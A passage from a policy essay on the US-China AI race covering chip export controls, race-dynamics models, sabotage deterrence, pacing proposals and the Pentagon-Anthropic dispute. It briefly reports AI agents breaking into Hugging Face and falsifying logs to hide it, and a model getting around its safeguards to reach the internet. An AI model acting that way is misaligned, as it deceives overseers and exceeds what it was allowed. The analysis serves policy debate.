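The second row uses the figures from the *TIME* essay on countries outside the race, and Anthropic cites the projection in the third.

People who run Chinese laboratories also say the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, whom Anthropic quotes, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." Executives might exaggerate a shortage to get looser rules or more state help, but DeepSeek's experience supports them. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but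 couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Nvidia disagrees, and it has billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake. Huang has said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already run well on Chinese hardware. That may be true, but DeepSeek discovered that training a new model is harder than running a finished one.

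### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. The charges have not been proven in court, but other evidence also points to large leaks. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who runs a technology analysis firm, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached China, and that some are at military research organizations. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, a top Blackwell chip, was recently found in a data center used by China Telecom. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under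 oath that some chips had ended up in China but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them.

Smuggling on this scale can't give China as much computing power as the United States, but it could give one company enough chips to train a frontier model. At about $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a B300, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. The real number would be different, because servers contain other expensive parts and older chips cost less. Sixty thousand chips is about 1 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

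Renting chips was easier, and until November 2026 it was usually legal. The controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so Alibaba and ByteDance could train their flagship models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, the Financial Times reported. A data center is much harder to hide than a crate of chips, so the new rule on renting may work better than the ban on smuggling. But it depends on suppliers finding out who the real customers are. If a data center refuses to identify them, the government will presume that the supplier knew about any prohibited use.

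Export controls do even less about distillation, because a laboratory that copies a model this way receives only text. Anthropic, which accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, argues that stricter chip controls would still help, since training on the copied answers takes computing power. But it takes much less than discovering how to produce such answers in the first place. An American company can make copying harder by checking its customers and limiting what they see. It can prevent copying by not selling its best model, but it would then lose most of the income that pays for the next one. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, though, and a company that only copied could never take the lead.

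DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. DeepSeek built R1 on another model, V3, which it said it had trained on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia could sell these chips, which had slower connections, to China until October 2023, so R1 partly showed what a talented team could do with hardware the controls still allowed. American officials and news reports say that a later DeepSeek model used banned chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out almost four years after the first controls, is stronger evidence against them. Wherever Moonshot got its computing power, the controls had not stopped it from getting enough to train the model.

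### A lead of months, not years

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Both estimates are well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

The figures measure different things. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch AI's comparison leaves out any better models that Chinese companies keep closed, so the gap between China and America may be smaller than it estimates. It also leaves out models that American companies use internally before releasing them, which could make the gap larger. Cyber ability matters a great deal to armies and intelligence agencies, but a lag on cyber tasks is weak evidence of a lag in medicine or chip design. A model distilled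 from an American one may also do better on familiar tests than in unfamiliar work.

It may seem odd that a country with so much less computing power is only a few months behind. Part of the reason is that everyone's requirements change so fast. Suppose, with an invented rate, that larger data centers and better methods together multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by ten every year. A follower with equally good methods whose resources grow at the same rate would then be behind by

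lag in years = log<sub>10</sub>(leader's computing power ÷ follower's computing power).

A leader with twice the follower's computing power would be less than four months ahead. With 11 times as much, it would be about a year ahead, and a two-year lead would require 100 times as much. On this simple model, the 11-to-1 advantage in the projection that Anthropic cites would give the United States only the low end of the lead Anthropic wants. If growth were slower, the same advantage would give a longer lead, about 18 months at fivefold growth a year.

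For a lag of four to seven months, the same formula gives a ratio of only two to four, much lower than the national figures. Copying, smuggling and renting may explain some of the difference. A Chinese laboratory can also put most of its chips into one model, while American companies divide theirs among several competing laboratories and hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic expects the American lead to grow by itself, but the measurements from the first half of 2026 don't show this yet. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* cites a late November CNBC report that tighter chip rules and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. This is a forecast, and the remote-access rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

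Measuring China's lag in months also leaves out part of what the controls do. A country with a tenth of the chips might match the best American model four months later but still be able to run far fewer copies of its own model. This would matter a great deal if the copies were doing scientific research or searching for software flaws. The controls may therefore limit how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is.

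### Whether the controls help Huawei

Huang's main objection is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed orders. Huawei can spend this money on better chips. Much of Nvidia's advantage, though, comes from software that it has improved for years by working with the most demanding laboratories. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could now help Huawei improve its software in the same way, because the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each chip.

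Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing decided to build its own chip industry long before Washington acted. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Looser rules might not have saved Nvidia's market either. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so it is now partly responsible for shielding Huawei from competition. Huang could answer that Chinese officials stopped trusting American suppliers because of the controls, and there is no way to know what would have happened without them.

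The objection is also stronger against limits on chips than on the tools used to make them. Selling China more Nvidia chips might take customers from Huawei, but selling it better chip-printing machines would help Huawei's factories make more and faster chips. A government that feared Chinese self-sufficiency above all could sell the chips and withhold the tools, which is roughly what Washington tried with the H200.

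Forecasts for Huawei differ widely. The investment firm Bernstein expects Chinese companies to be able to make more AI chips than China needs by 2028, according to Wccftech's *China AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China's production lines for high-bandwidth memory grow 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would still produce only 12 to 18 percent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to in 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because meeting demand at home is a much lower standard than matching Nvidia. In that case, Huawei would have become a serious company, but the United States would keep its advantage through the years that Anthropic considers decisive.

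### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The strongest evidence that Beijing isn't racing to build superintelligence is how it has handled Nvidia's H200 chip. In July 2026 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing began letting in a limited number case by case. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Chinese officials had also discouraged purchases of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025. A government that expected superintelligence by 2028, and thought it would determine who ruled the world, would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good AI chips in storage to help Huawei's sales.

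A less reassuring explanation is that the refusal could be part of a longer race in which China wants to depend on nobody. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Chinese laboratories could perhaps train models on these chips in foreign data centers, while Huawei kept its customers at home. Beijing may also have worried that Washington would cut off the supply again or had hidden something in the chips.

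China's official plans put more weight on using AI than on building superhuman AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets fit Jeffrey Ding's view that national power comes from spreading a technology widely. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst quoted in Global Times, expects the gap between the best models to last "for quite some time" but thinks China could do better at making useful AI cheap. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Beijing would have reason to sound unconcerned if it were losing the race. Still, the plan commits ministries and local officials to targets that have little to do with superintelligence.

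China is also investing less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, and it later said it would spend more. The same month Amazon said it expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. A country trying to overtake the United States at any cost would probably be spending much closer to American levels. The chip shortage explains some of the gap, but it doesn't explain why Beijing turned chips away.

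On the other side, the Chinese government put 344 billion yuan into the third round of its chip fund in 2024, and it now restricts foreign travel by leading AI researchers. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. Chinese and American executives alike say such things to attract investors and engineers, but DeepSeek and Alibaba keep building models near the frontier.

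The rivalry premise is therefore true of several Chinese companies but doubtful for the Chinese state. The government wants an independent chip industry, strong companies and AI throughout the economy and the army, which would make it a more dangerous rival. But if it were racing to build superintelligence, it would more likely have pooled its scarce chips in one national project and imported every H200 it could get. There is no public sign of such a project, though a secret one is possible. Beijing could also change its policy quickly, and the chips in Hong Kong were a short drive from the mainland.

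## Whether racing defeats its purpose: race models, sabotage and the 2026 dispute over pacing

Even if the Chinese government isn't racing toward superintelligence now, it could start in response to American racing. The case for racing would then depend on the premise that racing adds less danger than it averts.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why competitors might take risks that none of them would take alone. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level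 of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity," a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American laboratory has a capability of 1.5, a Chinese one has 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. The American laboratory first chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.7. The Chinese laboratory can beat this with a safety level just under 0.4. It would then have almost a 40 percent chance of success, and an American victory is worth nothing to it, so it would take the gamble. The American laboratory foresees this and cuts its own safety level to 0.4. Its score is now 1.1, which the Chinese laboratory can't beat even with no precautions at all. The Americans still win, but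 the chance of disaster has risen from 20 to 60 percent.

If enmity is only 0.5, the Chinese laboratory values a successful American AI at 0.5. When the Americans choose a safety level of 0.8, letting them win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the Chinese laboratory. Beating them is worth slightly less, so it has no reason to lower its own safety level to win, and the chance of disaster stays at 20 percent. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

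In these terms, the authoritarian-AI argument is a reason for Americans to have high enmity toward a Chinese project. That enmity may be justified, but in the model it makes a disaster more likely whichever side wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. For capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

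| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in this model because a team can use it to judge when cutting corners is worth the risk. A weak team might learn that it can't win carefully, or a leader might learn that a rival is close behind. The race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

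More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once the range of capabilities extends beyond about 3.8. At a range of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This exception probably doesn't help much with AI, because laboratories publish test scores and can try one another's products, so they know roughly how capable their rivals are. When teams know this, extra teams always add risk.

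Nobody has measured enmity or capability on these scales, so the model is a better guide to what raises or lowers the risk than to how high it is. It also assumes that the teams can't make agreements and that no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success, which excludes anyone who would rather be "dead than Red".

### When racing would pay

An official deciding whether to race also has to consider how bad a Chinese victory would be. Racing pays only if

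fall in the chance of authoritarian victory × harm of that victory > rise in the chance of losing control × harm of losing control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of an authoritarian victory from 30 to 15 percent and raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 16 percent. An official rates the harm of losing control at 100, because it might kill everyone, and the harm of an authoritarian victory at 50. By her ratings, racing averts 15 × 50 = 750 units of harm and adds 6 × 100 = 600, so she should support it. A colleague who accepts all her probabilities but rates the harm of an authoritarian victory at 30 should oppose racing, because it would avert only 450 units of harm and still add 600. The harm averted would equal the harm added if an authoritarian victory were rated at 40.

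Much of the difference between 30 and 50 could come from the permanence premise, which holds that superintelligence would make a ruler impossible to remove. A dictatorship lasting millions of years is far worse than one that might collapse after 40 years, as many have. People who doubt this premise therefore have less reason to race, even if they think as badly of the Party as anyone.

### The Manhattan Trap

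The sum leaves out war, the first danger that Katzke and Futerman discuss. They accept the assumptions of race supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. On those assumptions, if China saw that the United States was about to succeed, its leaders would have a reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, because afterwards they would have no defense. They might use hackers or conventional missiles, hoping that Washington wouldn't risk a nuclear war in reply.

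Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race without much risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts one of the assumptions. It might keep the project secret, but data centers that need as much electricity as a city are hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they can win, but then the race must be close, and the United States could lose. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

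Even a small added risk of war could make racing do more harm than it averts. If racing raises the chance of a great war by two percentage points, and the official rates the harm of such a war at 80, the harm from racing rises by 160 units to 760, which exceeds the 750 it averts.

The second danger Katzke and Futerman describe is losing control of the AI. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's army would be a mortal danger to its own country if it stopped obeying. They add that the sudden growth in ability needed for a decisive advantage would also make the AI hardest to control.

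They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easy to see if we rank the outcomes for one country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it races only if it expects its rival to, so inspections that prove the rival is holding back could stop the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

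Governments' beliefs about racing alone determine which dilemma they are in. A president who was sure that American engineers could control a superintelligence, and that China wouldn't attack first, would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's argument would not persuade that president until one of those beliefs changed.

Their optimism about inspections is also open to doubt. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But in 2026 the companies closest to such a system sell their models to millions of customers, and a data center that runs those models could also train a new one. Inspectors would have to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were.

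Another objection is that Chinese leaders may not believe superintelligence is near. Their willingness to leave hundreds of thousands of good AI chips in storage suggests they don't. This makes a preventive attack less likely for now but also weakens the case for the United States to race. The most dangerous time might come later, if an obvious American breakthrough convinced Beijing that it was about to lose.

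### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each great power can wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, neither gains much from racing for dominance. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and they contrast it with earlier calls to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence.

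If they are right, the feasibility premise is also doubtful, because a lead large enough to give the United States dominance is the kind China would most want to sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence through the threat of sabotage as promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both countries down. But the paper argues that sabotage would probably only delay progress and might escalate into a military conflict. If AI projects became very hard to hack, countries would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

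If every AI laboratory could keep intruders out of its systems, a government that wanted to stop one of them would have only violent ways of doing it. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has good reasons to do this, since criminals and spies would like to steal its models.

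### Whether a lead buys safety

Supporters of a race can answer many of these worries by saying that the leader will use its lead to be careful. The race model supports this answer. With full enmity and known capabilities, a leader 0.4 ahead has a 60 percent chance of disaster, but one 1 ahead can choose complete safety without falling behind. A country two years ahead could spend a year testing its most powerful system and still be first.

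They also say that treaties are easy to break. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret bioweapons program. An AI treaty might be even harder to police, because a satellite can photograph a data center but can't see what its computers are training. China could also be hard to sign up. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials "naturally" see American proposals for limits as "a trap," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

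But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and an American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory. In The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Dario Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for six months to do safety research might still be ahead of China but would probably fall behind its American competitors.

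American companies could therefore use their country's lead over China for safety only if they slowed down together, which would take an agreement or a law. Yet companies and politicians have often cited the race with China to oppose such laws.

### Amodei's case for pacing

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases from the summer of 2026 in which American companies lost control of some of their AI agents. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both happened while American companies had a lead over China, so the lead had not made their agents safe enough to prevent these incidents, though neither was the kind of catastrophe the race model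 is about.

In September an internal OpenAI model got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Under the race model, we would expect caution to have this effect on a company.

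The same month, Amodei argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He did not want the United States to stop while China continued, so he can recommend only as much slowing as the American lead allows. Bauschard's question about which abilities a country has to lead in could allow more slowing. If the United States needs to lead in cyber defense, for instance, it doesn't obviously need to be first to let AI design its own successors.

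The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the essay asked for far too little. He compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who suggests slowing to 50 when the driver should stop.

On November 30 Amodei published a second part with more specific proposals. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. He thinks current AI can't do this without people but may be able to soon. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also wants the government to be able to halt the development of models too powerful to contain, and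 outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would pass between recursive self-improvement taking off and AI reaching extreme capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would lengthen that period by only 84 days.

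Competition with China limits the proposal. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, but Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese laboratories didn't wait too, the rule could use up the whole lead. This probably overstates the loss, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. Still, waits long enough to satisfy someone like Häggström would be hard to combine with Amodei's refusal to let China pull ahead. Amodei tries to get around the problem by supporting three bills that would tighten chip export controls, to give the United States a larger lead.

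OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a shorter essay a few hours later. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which society could relax as people get better at controlling AI. They also want common standards, so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. As Reece notes, Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far ahead of people it gets. A cap on intelligence would be harder to enforce, because there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than humans a system is.

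Other people in the industry objected that the proposals went too far. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also said that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. His company might benefit from lighter rules, but he has a point about Anthropic's interests. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, after raising $81.3 billion, and slower AI development could benefit a company that is already near the front. But it could also lose customers by delaying its next model. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

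By then, some people who had urged America to win the race were also worried. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in 2025 that America had to win the AI war and later became Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his essay and a reply from the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

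### Trump's refusal and China's answer

The Democrats' large victories in the November midterm elections made Congress more likely to pass an AI safety law. But Trump had already rejected international limits at that month's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He called superintelligence "almost completely good," though he added that "we have to be careful." In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In the race model, a front-runner that fears losing its lead is under the most pressure to cut corners.

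At the same summit, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is weak evidence that China itself would slow down, because a government that is behind has an interest in slowing the country ahead of it.

Leading Chinese experts said they didn't want to slow AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong after the essays of November 30, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters most and that China should not hold back its AI industry unnecessarily. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought the pace should depend on evidence and the market, not on appeals from powerful people with interests of their own. DonanımHaber's *Çinli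 uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the experts nonetheless favored working with the United States on safety.

Their remarks suggest China might not follow an American slowdown. But Gao wanted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and Gong wanted companies to report serious incidents, as airlines do. Amodei also wants mandatory incident reports. The two countries might therefore agree on rules for particular dangers even if they can't agree on how fast to develop AI.

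### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials had tried this before, at talks in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon changed the subject to export controls, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. But that November, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It reconsidered in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

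In New York on September 20, officials discussed a channel for AI emergencies. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set one up and hold regular talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official texts. They are almost the same, except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

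An emergency channel could make the sabotage problem less dangerous. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

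*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In the race model, knowing more about a rival's capability usually makes things worse, but sharing a test for dangerous behavior can make precautions easier to take without revealing who is ahead. Officials would have to be careful about sharing the results, though, since they can reveal a good deal about what a model can do.

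After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI. But the leaders announced no breakthrough, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against the new American limits on renting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

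The next round of talks was due on November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but in early December it was unclear whether it had taken place. The two countries have so far not agreed to any limits on what either may build, or to inspections. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who estimated Huawei's share of computing power, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is not so far behind that it has stopped believing it can catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

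## Whether a democracy would use advanced AI better: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If the United States won the race without a war or a runaway AI, its government and companies would have the power that many Americans fear China would abuse. The stewardship premise is that a democracy would use this power better and would remain a democracy. The 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over what the American military could do with AI gives some early evidence on both points.

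### What Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The best public account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on emails between the two sides. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks and attacks targets without human involvement. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

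Dario Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." For example, American agencies can already buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk. They never had enough staff to study millions of people closely, but a model could do it, perhaps legally. A contract that allowed all lawful uses might therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

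On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

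Amodei said publicly that the company could not agree "in good conscience." On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his chief negotiator emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

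### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. Officials had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that once the military has a model, the company can't change it, shut it down, or see what the military asks it. The government did not rebut this.

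The government then said it feared that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no good reason to believe this. The memo justifying the designation was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced it, and included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. But she left the department free to buy its AI from another company.

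The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Its case was about a broader law, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions," ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motives made no legal difference. It also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms.

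Trump nominated both judges in the majority. Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush nominated, dissented. She said the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court also reverses this ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from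 using it in defense work. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

### What a Chinese company could have done

A Chinese laboratory that disliked an order from the army could stall, plead technical problems or ask a friendly ministry for help, but it could not safely do what Anthropic did. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue government agencies but bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in areas such as national defense. If the laboratory's founder publicly criticized the defense minister, officials could stop him from leaving the country without having to justify it to an independent court.

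The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI and Google employees were defending a competitor against the government, even though some of their employers' business depended on that government. It is hard to imagine engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek filing a similar brief against the People's Liberation Army.

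The dispute is less reassuring about what the American government wants. The department may only have wanted to make decisions about mass surveillance and autonomous killing itself, so its demand doesn't prove that it was planning either. But it insisted on having the choice and then, by Lin's account, tried to make an example of a company that objected. A smaller company might have given in to the pressure. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

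Anthropic's refusal also didn't keep AI away from the military. One company's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can buy from another. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer." Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was talking about a competitor, so his opinion isn't decisive.

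### Whether a company should decide

Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces do. That is a serious objection, even for people who like Anthropic's two limits, because they might dislike the limits another company set. A chief executive with a large business in China, for example, might refuse to let the army use AI to defend Taiwan. American voters could not remove him, and he wouldn't have to tell them his reasons.

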